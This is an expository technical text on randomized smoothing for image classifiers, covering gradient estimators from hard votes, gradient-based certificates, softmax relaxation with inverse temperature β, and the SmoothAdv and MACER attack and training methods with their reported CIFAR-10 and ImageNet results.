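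Salman and colleagues proposed the noise-weighted estimator as another way to attack smoothed classifiers. They write the gradient of the smoothed output in three forms: the gradient of an average, an average of gradients, and an average of outputs weighted by noise. They say the derivation also holds for hard labels. This is true of the first and third forms, which are the two that matter, but the average of gradients is zero for hard labels. The estimator is unbiased, and it saves time and memory because it needs only the network's outputs, not back-propagation. An attacker can also drop the logarithm in the loss, since lowering the correct class's vote share raises its negative logarithm anyway.

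### Why it is weak on images

The estimator loses its advantage as the number of pixels grows. With 3,072 pixel values and σ = 0.5, a noise vector δ has a length of about 27.7 (0.5 times the square root of 3,072). Dividing δ by σ² increases its length to about 111, while the gradient being estimated has a length of at most 0.8.

The figure of 0.8 follows from Stein's lemma and a symmetry. Each noise vector is as likely as its mirror image in a given direction, so the slope along that direction equals half the average of (noise along the direction) × (vote minus mirrored vote), divided by σ². The two votes differ by at most 1, and the noise along the direction has a mean absolute size of about 0.8σ. The slope is therefore at most 0.4/σ, which is 0.8 for σ = 0.5. Delattre and colleagues (2023) pair noise vectors this way, and their bound is half the one Salman and colleagues had derived without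 the pairing.

Averaging over n copies reduces the random error in the gradient estimate only by a factor of √n. For an image whose vote share is one half and whose gradient is as long as possible, an estimate from 128 copies is the sum of the true gradient, with length 0.8, and a random error with length about 6.9. The estimate typically points about 83 degrees away from the true direction, and 90 degrees would mean it carried no information. Reducing the error to the length of the gradient takes about 9,700 copies. This is far fewer than the 30 million needed for finite differences, because every copy provides information about every pixel, but it is still a lot for a single step of an attack.

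For most images that an attacker cares about, the gradient is harder to estimate than for this one. Levine and colleagues show that the largest possible gradient at vote share p is φ(Φ⁻¹(p))/σ. At p = 0.99 and σ = 0.5 this is only 0.053, because small changes to the image barely affect a vote share so close to 1. By the same calculation as before, it would take 4.3 million noisy copies of the image to reduce the error in the estimate to the length of the gradient itself.

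Salman and colleagues found that the attack based on this estimator was "quite weak". On CIFAR-10, the smoothed classifiers kept much of the accuracy that they lost under the main attack, which differentiates averaged softmax scores. Salman and colleagues suspected that the estimator's variance was too high, but left the matter to future work. Their explanation is consistent with the arithmetic, since they list at most 128 copies for their attacks. They seem to have fed the estimator softmax scores instead of votes, so their comparison doesn't directly test the hard-label version. Votes would probably not have done better, because the long noise vectors are the problem in both cases.

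Some of the variance is avoidable. The noise vectors average to zero, so subtracting a constant b from every vote leaves the expected estimate unchanged, but a suitable b greatly reduces the variance when the vote is confident. At p = 0.99, the plain estimator adds up the noise vectors of the 99% of copies that voted for the winning class, which should cancel almost completely but don't quite. With b = 1, those copies contribute nothing, and the estimator adds up only the noise vectors of the other 1%, with the sign reversed. This reduces the number of copies needed from 4.3 million to about 43,000. Mohapatra and colleagues subtract one half, which is a safe choice when the share is unknown but reduces the number only by a factor of four in this example.

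Mirrored pairs work about as well for confident votes. For each δ, one also labels the copy at x − δ and counts the pair only if exactly one of the two labels is c. An attacker can also take many small steps with fresh noise at each, so that part of the error averages out. But the remaining noise vectors are still about 111 long, and for a given vote share the number of copies needed still grows in proportion to the number of pixels.

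The estimator doesn't solve the training problem either. It recovers the gradient with respect to x because the noise is added to x. Weighting votes by pixel noise doesn't show how the votes would change if the network's parameters changed.

### Certificates that use the gradient

Vote-only gradients have been more useful for proofs than for attacks. The usual certified radius assumes the worst-case base classifier, which has a flat boundary and the largest gradient possible for its vote share. If the real gradient is smaller, the base classifier cannot be this worst case, and the true safe distance must be larger than the usual radius.

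Levine et al. and Mohapatra et al. independently derived the same certificate from this observation in the same year. Levine et al. call it second-order because it uses a limit on how fast the slope of a smoothed function can change, while Mohapatra et al. call it first-order because it uses the first derivative.

With a smaller gradient, the worst base classifier gives label A only in a slab between two parallel boundaries. One boundary is close to x in the direction of the attack, and the other is on the opposite side. If the gradient is zero, x is in the middle of the slab, and half the votes for other labels fall on each side. The table gives the certified radius for σ = 0.5 in this most favourable case, calculated from the formula the two papers share.

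| Vote share of A | Radius from the share alone | Radius if the gradient is known to be zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.13 | 0.34 |
| 0.80 | 0.42 | 0.63 |
| 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.82 |
| 0.99 | 1.16 | 1.29 |

At this noise level the gain never exceeds about 0.23. The gain is limited because the gradient can be zero even when the losing regions do not surround x evenly. Two regions on opposite sides are enough to cancel it, and the attacker needs only one of them. Levine and colleagues prove that no larger radius follows from the share and the gradient together, and present this as a negative result about the whole approach.

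The certificate avoids part of the sampling problem because it needs only the gradient's length, not its direction. According to Mohapatra and colleagues, estimating the full vector with high confidence would take about 10 billion copies for a CIFAR-10 image and nearly a trillion for an ImageNet image. Attacks need far fewer copies, presumably because an attacker can use a rough direction, while a certificate must bound the error with a stated probability.

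One can estimate the gradient's length by taking two independent noisy copies and multiplying their votes by the dot product of their noise vectors. The average of this product, divided by σ⁴, is the squared length of the gradient. Because the two noise vectors are independent, their random parts average to zero instead of adding up across thousands of pixels. Levine and colleagues use each copy in one pair, and the number of copies they need grows in proportion to the number of pixels. Mohapatra and colleagues split the copies into two groups, average the noise-weighted votes within each group, and take the dot product of the two averages. This compares every copy in one group with every copy in the other, and the number needed grows only with the square root of the number of pixels.

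Even so, the first of these estimators took too much computation to use on real images. Levine and colleagues tested it on handwritten digits shrunk to 7 by 7 pixels and saw no significant gain in radius with fewer than 10 million copies per image. With too few copies, the new certificate can be worse than the ordinary one, because the permitted failure rate has to cover two estimates instead of one, which slightly weakens the lower bound on the vote share.

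Mohapatra and colleagues worked with full-sized images, using 200,000 copies for CIFAR-10 and 1.25 million for ImageNet. On networks trained by Cohen and colleagues, certified accuracy for ordinary l2 attacks rose only marginally. The gains were much larger for two other kinds of attack. In one, the change to the image is measured by the l1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes to the pixel values. In the other, it is measured by the l2 norm, but only the red channel may be altered.

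This difference arises because the new certified region is no longer a ball. It extends furthest in the direction in which the vote share rises and least in the opposite direction. An unrestricted l2 attacker can choose the least favourable direction, so only the shortest distance matters. An attacker confined to the red channel usually cannot change the image in that direction. For l1 attacks, certified accuracy was still lower than with uniform-noise smoothing, although uniform noise does poorly against l2 attacks.

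### Other information in the same votes

Levine and colleagues found a more efficient way to use the locations of the losing votes. Their "dipole smoothing" labels each noisy copy x + δ together with its mirror image x − δ and records how often both receive label A. If neither copy receives label A, the two losing votes lie on opposite sides of x, and no single change can move the image towards both. A high rate of such pairs therefore implies a larger radius. The method's sampling error doesn't depend on the number of pixels, so they could apply it to CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The improvements there were modest and came mostly with a million copies and for images whose radius was already small. For images with large radii, the extra estimation error sometimes reduced the radius, typically by less than 1%.

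In principle, votes determine every derivative of a vote share, not just the gradient. Differentiating the noise density repeatedly gives a formula for each derivative as an average of hard labels with different weights. Since the Taylor series of a vote share determines it everywhere, knowing every derivative at x exactly would show exactly where the share of A falls to one half. Mohapatra and colleagues infer that certain proofs of the limits of randomized smoothing, which assume that only the vote share is known, cannot extend to certificates that use derivatives.

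In practice the gains have been small. *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (2022) reports that information beyond the second order is hard to exploit. It describes the improvements for l2 attacks, and for attacks that limit the largest change to any pixel value, as marginal, and says they require around a million copies per image. It proposes instead to count votes under a second noise distribution as well, with about 100,000 copies. Ettedgui, Araujo and colleagues (2022) give a theoretical argument for this approach in *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing*. The standard certificate ignores how the boundary between labels curves near the image, and they prove that votes under several noise distributions can recover enough of the boundary's shape to approximate the best possible certificate as closely as one likes.

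## How softmax averaging supplies a gradient

The sample average of the noisy copies' softmax scores, unlike the average of their votes, has a gradient that an attack or a training run can use. The two averages estimate somewhat different functions, and the inverse temperature β controls how different they are.

### From one-hot vectors to scores

Salman and colleagues derive the replacement in an appendix. They start from the vote share as an average of one-hot vectors:

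p_c(x) = E[ν(z(x + δ))_c]

Here z is the vector of logits and ν is the one-hot map, which is the inner arg max. They replace it with softmax:

p_c(x) ≈ E[exp(β z_c(x + δ)) / Σ_j exp(β z_j(x + δ))]

The right-hand side is the mean score G_c(x). As β grows, softmax approaches ν on every noisy copy that has a single largest logit. Because scores stay between 0 and 1, their average also approaches the vote share if exact ties have probability zero. An attacker who wants to lower the vote share of the correct class can therefore lower its mean score instead. At β = 1 the network needs no change, because its last layer already computes those scores.

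### Which copies cause the error

Suppose there are two classes, A and B, and let d be A's logit minus B's on some noisy copy. A's score is 1/(1 + exp(−βd)). If d is positive, the copy votes for A, and the score falls short of that full vote by 1/(1 + exp(βd)). If d is negative, A gets no vote but still gets a score of 1/(1 + exp(−βd)). In both cases the size of the error is

1/(1 + exp(β|d|))

The error is one half for a copy on the boundary. At β = 1, it is 0.27 for a logit gap of 1, 0.05 for a gap of 3 and 0.007 for a gap of 5. Nearly all of the error therefore comes from copies with small logit gaps.

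Only the product β|d| matters, so multiplying all the logits by 10 has the same effect as raising β from 1 to 10. A value of β that suits one network may be far too small or too large for another.

In the earlier example with ten copies, six scored A at 0.55 and four scored it at 0.05, so A had a vote share of 0.6 and a mean score of 0.35. Replacing votes with scores reduces the contribution of each of the six undecided copies by 0.45, which lowers the average by 0.27. It increases the contribution of each of the four confident copies by 0.05, which raises the average by 0.02. At β = 10, the loss on each undecided copy shrinks to 0.12. The soft average first gives the same class as the vote at a β of about 8.

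With many classes, the error on a single copy can be much larger than one half. If the top logit exceeds each of 999 others by 3, the top class gets the whole vote but a score of only 0.02 at β = 1, because the 999 small terms in the softmax denominator add up. At β = 5, its score is above 0.999. Trained networks rarely spread their scores this evenly, but a β adequate for ten classes may not be adequate for a thousand.

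The error also matters for judging whether an attack has worked. With two classes, an attacker who pushes A's mean score below 0.5 has changed the soft average's prediction, but A is only guaranteed to have lost the vote if its mean score is below 0.25, which puts B's above 0.75. Salman and colleagues found that, in practice, adversarial examples that worked well against the soft average also worked well against the vote.

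### The step example with a sigmoid

The one-dimensional example used a classifier that returns 1 above zero and 0 below it, with x = 0.3 and σ = 0.5. This is the simplest two-class linear classifier. An appendix to *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* shows that the exact vote share for such classifiers is Φ(d/σ), where d is the distance to the boundary. In the example, the vote share was Φ(0.6) = 0.726 and its slope in x was 0.666.

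Now replace the step with the sigmoid 1/(1 + exp(−βx)), which is the softmax score when the logit gap equals x. Its average over Gaussian noise has no simple formula. The usual way round this is the probit approximation, which swaps the sigmoid for Φ(βx/1.702). The two curves never differ by more than 0.01. Since Φ is itself the probability of a Gaussian event, the swap amounts to adding a second Gaussian noise, with standard deviation 1.702/β, to a hard vote. The two noises combine into one:

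G(x) ≈ Φ(x / √(σ² + (1.702/β)²))

At β = 1, the combined noise has a standard deviation of 1.77 instead of 0.5, and the approximation gives a mean score of 0.57 and a slope of 0.22. At β = 10, the standard deviation is 0.53, and the approximation gives a mean score of 0.715 and a slope of 0.64. Numerical integration of the sigmoid itself gives 0.570 and 0.232 at β = 1, and 0.714 and 0.640 at β = 10, so the approximation is good except for a 4% error in the slope at β = 1.

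The slope at β = 1 is about a third of the true one. This error would matter a great deal to someone estimating the vote share, but often much less to an attacker, who may need only the gradient's direction. For a linear classifier on an image with thousands of pixels, the gradient of every copy's score is perpendicular to the boundary, and so is the gradient of the exact vote share. The soft average therefore gives exactly the right direction at any β, even from one copy, while the noise-weighted vote count needs thousands of copies for even a rough direction.

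Deep networks have curved boundaries, and the scores of different noisy copies have gradients in different directions. For these networks, β does affect the direction of the average gradient, because it determines each copy's weight in the average.

### Noise on the logits

*Gumbel noise* makes the idea of a second noise exact. It comes from a skewed distribution that statisticians use to model the largest of many values. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024), a textbook, proves that adding independent Gumbel noise to each logit and taking the arg max selects each class with probability equal to its softmax score. Noise of scale 1/β gives the softmax with inverse temperature β.

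A soft average is therefore a hard vote with two sources of randomness, Gaussian noise on the pixels and Gumbel noise on the logits. Adding the Gumbel noise is one way to run the lottery in the earlier argument that every soft average is also a vote. With two classes, only the difference between the two Gumbel draws matters. This difference has a standard deviation of about 1.81/β, and the probit approximation replaces its distribution with a Gaussian of nearly the same width.

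Soft averages also help with training because the Gumbel noise, unlike the Gaussian noise, enters after the network's weights and so smooths the output with respect to them. In the earlier example of a network whose only weight is a bias b, the softmax score rises smoothly as b crosses zero, whereas the vote share jumps. If b is the logit gap, the softmax score is 1/(1 + exp(−βb)).

### The price of a large β

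A larger β brings the soft average closer to the vote, but when β is very large, the gradient comes from very few copies.

In the step example, a copy with score s contributes βs(1 − s) to the estimated slope. This contribution is largest on the boundary, where it equals β/4, and is close to zero when the copy is more than a few times 1/β away. For large β, copies within 3/β of the boundary contribute about 90% of the slope. The last column gives the typical random error in a slope estimated from 1,000 copies.

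| β | Mean score | Slope | Copies within 3/β of the boundary | Random error in the slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.570 | 0.232 | nearly 100% | 0.0007 |
| 10 | 0.714 | 0.640 | 39% | 0.03 |
| 100 | 0.726 | 0.666 | 4% | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 0.726 | 0.666 | 0.4% | 0.33 |

The growth of the error follows from the second moment of the contributions, which is the average of their squares. When β is large, the copies that matter lie in a band so narrow that their density is almost constant across it. That density is 0.666, the slope of the exact vote share. The second moment is then 0.666 times the integral of β²s²(1 − s)² over the copy's position t. Since s changes at the rate ds/dt = βs(1 − s), the integral becomes

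β ∫ s(1 − s) ds = β/6

where s runs from 0 to 1. The second moment is about 0.11β, while the mean stays near 0.666, so the number of copies needed for a given precision grows roughly in proportion to β. This is the problem with the steep ramp again, with β setting the steepness.

When β is above about 19, the sigmoid's slope estimate is noisier than the noise-weighted vote count, but this comparison holds only in one dimension.

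As β grows, the estimated slope approaches that of the exact vote share if there are enough copies at each β. If the set of copies is fixed, the sample average instead turns back into a stepwise count, and its gradient goes to zero almost everywhere.

The slope is systematically too low when β is small and too noisy when β is large. In the step example, the total error is smallest at a β of about 12 with 1,000 copies and about 4 with eight copies. These values depend on the scale of the logits and wouldn't carry over to an image network. For large samples, the best β grows only with the fifth root of the number of copies.

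### Tests of β

Salman and colleagues set β to 1 and left open whether another value would give stronger attacks or better training. They expected a larger β to improve the best solution of the approximate problem but also to make that problem harder to solve, and could not say which effect would be larger.

Zhai and colleagues later varied β in MACER, whose training loss includes a certified radius computed from soft averages. In this experiment, they averaged over 16 noisy copies of each image. They then certified the trained networks with hard votes, so β affected only training. The table shows the average certified radius on CIFAR-10, with misclassified images counted as zero.

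| β in training | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.513 | 0.696 |
| 2 | 0.534 | 0.719 |
| 4 | 0.549 | 0.703 |
| 8 | 0.541 | 0.713 |
| 16 | 0.556 | 0.712 |
| 32 | 0.549 | 0.705 |
| 64 | 0.517 | 0.579 |

Raising β above 1 brings some gain, then a plateau, then a loss, as the step example would suggest. The plateau is wide and uneven, and there is only one figure per setting, so 16 beating 8 or 32 is weak evidence that it is the better value. At σ = 0.50, the best β in the table is 2. Larger values also lowered accuracy there. The smoothed classifier correctly labelled 67% of unaltered images at β = 1, 60% at β = 16 and 45% at β = 64.

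Zhai and colleagues applied the large β only to the radius term and reported that this kept training stable. They describe their result as similar to a finding by Salman and colleagues, but the appendix they cite only raises an open question about β and contains no experiment on it. The sweep also doesn't test half of that question, whether a larger β makes attacks stronger.

The value 16 has since become something of a default. *Promoting Robustness of Randomized Smoothing* (Liu, Hoang and colleagues, 2023) combined MACER's radius term with adversarial examples and used β = 16 at every noise level on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

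### The plug-in gradient

To attack an image x whose correct class is y, one wants to raise −log G_y(x), the cross-entropy loss of the soft average. The exact mean score is out of reach, so Salman and colleagues plug in a sample average over m noisy copies:

L̂(x) = −log((1/m) Σ_i F_y(x + δ_i))

They hold the noise draws fixed and differentiate with respect to x. By the chain rule, and because the two factors of 1/m cancel,

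∇L̂(x) = −Σ_i ∇F_y(x + δ_i) / Σ_i F_y(x + δ_i)

This is the plug-in gradient. Back-propagation computes each term in the numerator, so m copies take about m times as much computation as an ordinary gradient.

A small rearrangement shows what the formula does. The gradient of a score equals the score times the gradient of its logarithm, so

∇L̂(x) = Σ_i w_i ∇(−log F_y(x + δ_i)), with w_i = F_y(x + δ_i) / Σ_j F_y(x + δ_j)

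The plug-in gradient is a weighted average of the cross-entropy gradients on the individual copies, with each copy weighted in proportion to its score for the correct class.

### The log of the mean and the mean of the logs

It is easy to write down a slightly different loss by taking the logarithm on each copy first and averaging afterwards:

(1/m) Σ_i −log F_y(x + δ_i)

This is the average cross-entropy loss over the noisy copies, and its gradient gives every copy the same weight, 1/m. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* suggested attacking smoothed classifiers with this loss. Salman and colleagues argue that raising it produces an adversarial example for the base classifier that still works under noise, whereas raising the negative log of the mean lowers the smoothed classifier's score for the correct class.

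Suppose a classifier gives the correct class a score of 0.9 on one noisy copy of an input and 0.01 on another, where the attack has already succeeded. When the attacker differentiates the log of the mean score, the gradient of the first copy's log score gets a weight of 0.9/0.91, or about 99%, and the second copy's gets about 1%. Differentiating the mean of the log scores weights the two equally.

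The gradients of the log of the mean and the mean of the logs differ more than an even split suggests, because the cross-entropy gradient is larger on copies with a low score. With two classes, it is proportional to 1 minus the score. If the logit gaps of both copies are equally sensitive to the pixels, the correctly classified copy contributes about 90% of the gradient for the log of the mean, while the misclassified copy contributes about 91% for the mean of the logs.

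Such an attack can appear to make a lot of progress without doing any damage. Pushing the second copy's score from 0.01 to 0.0001 raises the mean of the negative logs from 2.36 to 4.66, but it lowers the mean score only from 0.455 to 0.450 and changes no votes.

The gradient of the log of the mean comes mainly from copies on which the classifier is unsure, because a score near 0 or near 1 has almost no gradient. If the classifier is confident and correct on nearly all copies, the plug-in gradient is tiny, although its direction may still be informative.

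For training, the mean of the logs is a more sensible choice than the log of the mean. Because the logarithm is concave, the negative mean of the logs is never smaller than the negative log of the mean, so a network that makes the first loss small also makes the second small. Ordinary training on noisy images minimizes the first loss, and *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* justifies this in an appendix by treating softmax as a differentiable stand-in for arg max. The same argument does not work for an attacker, who wants to make the loss large, because the first loss can be large while the second is small.

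When m = 1, the two losses are identical because there is nothing to average. Salman and colleagues used a single noisy copy per image to construct attacks during their ImageNet training, so the distinction they call crucial in practice did not affect the gradient formula there.

### Why the plug-in gradient is biased

The plug-in gradient is a ratio of two sample averages. Each average is correct in expectation, but their ratio generally isn't, because underestimating the denominator increases the ratio's magnitude more than overestimating it by the same amount decreases it.

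Suppose that half of all noisy copies give the correct class a score of 0.9 and half give it 0.01. For two classes and β = 1, the table gives the expected plug-in loss and the expected size of its gradient. The size of the gradient is the rate at which the loss rises when every copy's logit gap shrinks by the same amount.

| Noisy copies m | Expected loss | Expected gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.36 | 0.545 |
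| 2 | 1.57 | 0.327 |
| 4 | 1.05 | 0.167 |
| 8 | 0.87 | 0.117 |
| Exact average | 0.79 | 0.110 |

The first row is the mean of the logs and the last is the log of the mean. On average, a plug-in gradient with m copies is the gradient of a loss between the two. In this example, the average gradient with one copy is nearly five times too large, mostly because of draws in which that copy scores 0.01. With eight copies, the most that Salman and colleagues used in training, it is about 6% too large.

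As m grows, the numerator converges to the gradient of the exact mean score and the denominator to the mean score itself. Because softmax scores are never exactly zero, the ratio converges too, and for large m the bias shrinks in proportion to 1/m. Salman and colleagues state this convergence for a smooth F. It also holds for networks with the common ReLU activation, which have kinks, because a random copy almost never lands on one. The argument fails only for functions with jumps, such as votes.

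The bias matters less to an attack than it might appear from the table. Without the logarithm, the attacker would lower the sample mean score directly, and the gradient of that score, (1/m) Σ ∇F_y(x + δ_i), is an unbiased estimate of the smoothed score's gradient. For the same draws, the plug-in gradient is the negative of this vector divided by the sample mean score. An attack that moves a fixed distance at each step therefore takes the same step either way. This may partly explain why Salman and colleagues found that the biased estimator "performs very well in practice".

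### Other ways to relax arg max

The straight-through estimator and Gumbel-softmax are the two best-known alternatives for getting a gradient through an arg max, but neither seems to help much with a vote.

The straight-through estimator uses hard labels to compute the output and the softmax derivative to compute the gradient. Applied to the negative logarithm of a vote share, it would divide the sum of the score gradients by the number of votes for the correct class, while the plug-in gradient divides it by the sum of the scores. For the same draws, both gradients point in the same direction and give the same fixed-length attack step, unless the correct class has no votes, in which case the straight-through version divides by zero. The directions could differ for a loss that combines several classes, such as the certified radius.

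Gumbel-softmax adds Gumbel noise to the logits and then applies softmax instead of arg max, which produces random scores that are nearly one-hot when β is large. It is useful when a later part of the computation needs something close to a single random choice. For example, *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) considers perturbations drawn from one of several Gaussian distributions and uses Gumbel-softmax to make the choice of distribution differentiable. It does not relax the labels. The paper bounds the error introduced by relaxing the choice of distribution, for losses that change at a limited rate and perturbations of limited size.

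A smoothed classifier does not need to sample Gumbel noise, because it only adds up the contributions of the noisy copies of the input. The average of the arg max over Gumbel noise is exactly the softmax score, so sampling the noise would add variance to the estimate without bringing it any closer to the hard vote.

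## Attacks and training that use the soft average

Much of the progress in certified accuracy in 2019 and 2020 came from optimizing the soft average and then certifying the hard vote. Salman et al. and others computed gradients through averaged softmax scores, used them to attack images or train the base classifier, and ran the usual vote-counting procedure, CERTIFY, on the result.

### What has to carry over

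Training on the soft average can't make a certificate wrong, because CERTIFY counts the base classifier's votes and the theorem holds however that classifier was trained. If the training doesn't help the votes, the certified radii are small. But an attack that lowers the mean score without changing the vote makes a classifier look more robust than it is.

Training on the soft average works only if a high mean score G for the correct class brings a high vote share p. The earlier inequality p ≥ 2G − 1 partly guarantees this. For example, a mean score of 0.95 implies a vote share of at least 0.9, which certifies a radius of about 0.64 at σ = 0.5. But training controls the scores only on training images, so testing is needed to find out whether the votes improve on new images.

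The mean score can fall without any copy changing its label, so the attacker assumes that changes that lower the mean score will also push many copies across the boundary. This is plausible because a copy's score has to fall before its label flips, but the evidence comes from experiments on particular networks rather than a theorem.

### The attack and its number of draws

Salman and colleagues used the name SmoothAdv for both their attack and the training method built on it. The attack follows the plug-in gradient to increase the negative log of the mean score. They tested the attack on the CIFAR-10 networks from Cohen and colleagues, using 20 steps of projected gradient descent, and classified the attacked images with PREDICT, which takes a hard vote.

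With only one noisy copy in the gradient, SmoothAdv was weaker than an ordinary attack that ignored the smoothing and targeted the base classifier. It grew much stronger as the number of copies rose, with no noticeable gain beyond 128.

The attack is probably weak with one draw because it keeps the same noise at every step, so it attacks a single noisy copy and can exploit quirks that other copies don't share. With 128 draws, a change has to lower the average over 128 different copies. At 20 steps, this takes 2,560 forward and backward passes through the network per image, which is still far fewer than the noise-weighted estimator would need.

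The gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under such an attack limits how much more damage a better attack could do. This is because, apart from CERTIFY's small failure rate, accuracy under the worst possible attack of length r is at least the certified accuracy at r and at most the accuracy under any actual attack of that length. Adding draws narrowed the gap, which is the main evidence that lowering the soft average also changes votes.

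Accuracy under attack rose as PREDICT drew more noisy copies of the input, because it abstained less often. An evaluation that uses few copies can therefore make an attack look stronger than it is against the ideal smoothed classifier.

### One SmoothAdv training step

Adversarial training attacks each training image with the current network and then updates the weights on the attacked version. Salman and colleagues adapted it to smoothing. For an image x with label y, one step goes like this:

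1. Draw m noise vectors δ_1 to δ_m and keep them.
2. Set x̂ = x. Add each noise vector to x̂, average the scores for y over the m copies, and compute the plug-in gradient with respect to the pixels.
3. Move x̂ in the direction that raises the loss. If x̂ is now further than ε from x, move it back to the nearest allowed point.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the attack has taken T steps, with the same m noise vectors each time.
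5. Add those noise vectors to the final x̂, give all m copies the label y, and update the weights on them with the ordinary cross-entropy loss.

On CIFAR-10, m ranged from 1 to 8 and T from 2 to 10. Each projected gradient step had size 2ε/T, which lets the attack reach the edge of the allowed region and then move along it. During training, ε rose from 0 to its full value over the first ten epochs (passes through the training set). Some runs replaced projected gradient descent with DDN, an attack that searches for the nearest adversarial example instead of the most damaging one within a fixed distance.

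The method uses both losses compared in the previous section. The attack in step 2 takes the log of the mean score, and the weight update in step 5 takes the mean of the log scores.

Reusing the noise keeps the loss the same function of x̂ at every step of the attack, whereas fresh draws would change it slightly each time. Salman and colleagues say only that the reuse intuitively helps to stabilize the process. Reusing the noise also means that the weights are updated on exactly the noisy copies that the attack was optimized on.

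With m = 1 there is nothing to average, so the attack searches within ε of the single noisy image x + δ for a point that the base classifier gets wrong, and training uses that point. This is ordinary adversarial training on noisy images.

Salman and colleagues compared SmoothAdv with a simpler recipe that attacks the clean image through the base classifier and adds noise afterwards. SmoothAdv gave higher certified accuracy. Both methods used only one noise draw in this test, so the comparison shows that adding noise before the attack helps, but it doesn't test averaging. They also trained their ImageNet networks with one draw. The evidence for averaging comes from CIFAR-10, where networks trained with more draws tended to certify more images.

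### What SmoothAdv gained

At an l2 radius of 0.5, certified accuracy rose from Cohen and colleagues' 49% to 56% on ImageNet, and from their 43% to 58% on CIFAR-10. The table gives more CIFAR-10 results, in percent, for the best network at each radius.

| Training | r = 0.25 | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.5 | r = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy images only (Cohen and colleagues) | 61 | 43 | 22 | 13 | 7 |
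| SmoothAdv | 73 | 58 | 38 | 29 | 18 |
| SmoothAdv with extra data | 81 | 63 | 37 | 29 | 18 |

The extra data were a small-image version of ImageNet, used for pretraining, and 500,000 unlabelled images with labels predicted by another network. They helped at small radii but hardly at all at radii of 1.0 or more.

Each SmoothAdv figure is the best from a large grid of settings, so selection may inflate it slightly, but the gain is too large for selection to explain much of it. Even among networks trained with one draw and two attack steps, the best reached 53% at radius 0.5. Salman and colleagues also report that their networks' certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, which is a proven lower bound, was higher than the earlier networks' accuracy under the SmoothAdv attack.

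The loss in plain accuracy depends on ε. With σ = 0.5, two steps of DDN and one draw, raising ε from 0.25 to 2.0 cut plain accuracy from 64% to 47% and raised certified accuracy at radius 1.5 from 15% to 26%. The loss can be much smaller at σ = 0.25. In a comparison by Zhai and colleagues, one SmoothAdv network raised certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 43% to 57% and lowered plain accuracy only from 75% to 74%.

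The extra computation is harder to avoid. Training that network used eight noise draws and ten attack steps, so each image needed 80 passes for the attack and eight more for the weight update, compared with one pass in ordinary noise training. Zhai and colleagues measured each epoch as taking 63 times as long as ordinary noise training.

### MACER: training on the radius itself

Zhai and colleagues removed the attack from training in their method, MACER. A smoothed classifier fails at radius r if its label is wrong, or if its label is right but its certified radius is smaller than r. MACER has one loss term for each failure. The first is the cross-entropy loss of the averaged scores. The second rewards a larger certified radius, but only for images that the soft average already classifies correctly.

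A counted radius has no gradient to follow, so MACER computes the radius from mean scores instead of vote shares. Let Ĝ_y be the sample mean score of the correct class, Ĝ_B that of the strongest other class, and

ξ = Φ⁻¹(Ĝ_y) − Φ⁻¹(Ĝ_B)

The soft radius is then σξ/2, and every step from the weights to ξ has a derivative.

The problem is the slope of Φ⁻¹, which is about 2.5 at a probability of 0.5, 38 at 0.99 and 2,500 at 0.9999, and grows without limit as the probability approaches 0 or 1. Training that keeps enlarging the radius pushes Ĝ_y towards 1 and Ĝ_B towards 0, where the slope is largest.

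In exact arithmetic, softmax would cancel much of this growth, because a score near 1 barely changes with its logits. But in the usual 32-bit arithmetic, a two-class score rounds to exactly 1 once β times the logit gap passes about 17. With β = 16, a gap slightly above 1 is enough. If every copy's score rounds to 1, Φ⁻¹ of their average is infinite, and the gradient is computed as infinity times zero.

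MACER's remedy is a hinge loss, which stops rewarding the radius once ξ reaches a chosen limit γ. The full loss is

−log Ĝ_y + (λσ/2) · max(γ − ξ, 0)

where λ sets the weight of the second term. An image with ξ above γ contributes nothing to that term, so the extreme slopes never enter the gradient. Zhai and colleagues prove that the slope stays bounded for the images that remain.

The bound is large. They used γ = 8, and with two classes the hinge then switches off at a mean score of about 0.99997, where Φ⁻¹ has a slope of roughly 7,500. The corresponding radius is 4σ, above the 3.8σ that CERTIFY can reach with 100,000 draws, so the limit excludes almost no radius that anyone could certify. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.25, a tighter limit of γ = 2 lowered the average certified radius from 0.556 to 0.455.

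All the main runs used β = 16 in the radius term. They averaged over 16 noisy copies per image on CIFAR-10 and two on ImageNet. The number of copies matters more here than in SmoothAdv, since computing the loss requires a usable estimate of the radius itself. With σ = 0.5 on CIFAR-10, the average certified radius was 0.306 with one copy, 0.589 with two and 0.712 with 16.

Setting λ to zero removes the radius term from the loss. At σ = 0.5, the average radius was 0.491 with ordinary noise training, 0.515 with λ = 0 and 0.726 with the radius term. At σ = 0.25, the corresponding figures were 0.416, 0.488 and 0.556, so about half of the gain over ordinary noise training there came from averaging over 16 copies and training longer.

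The reported average certified radii put MACER slightly ahead of SmoothAdv everywhere:

| Data and σ | Noisy images only | SmoothAdv | MACER |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0.25 | 0.416 | 0.538 | 0.556 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.50 | 0.491 | 0.709 | 0.726 |
| CIFAR-10, 1.00 | 0.458 | 0.787 | 0.792 |
| ImageNet, 0.25 | 0.470 | 0.528 | 0.544 |
| ImageNet, 0.50 | 0.720 | 0.815 | 0.831 |
| ImageNet, 1.00 | 0.863 | 1.003 | 1.008 |

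MACER's lead on CIFAR-10 disappeared when Jeong and Shin (2020), in *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers*, ran the released networks on the full test set. MACER's averages fell to 0.531, 0.691 and 0.744, below SmoothAdv's at all three noise levels. Jeong and Shin traced the difference to MACER's code, which by default certified 500 consecutive test images. The β sweep in the previous section contains the same 0.556 at β = 16, so it presumably also used those 500 images, and its small differences deserve even less weight.

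### Faster than what?

Zhai and colleagues say that MACER takes 39% less training time than adversarial training on ImageNet. Cullen and colleagues report that MACER increased training time 40-fold on their system. The two statements are compatible because the baselines differ.

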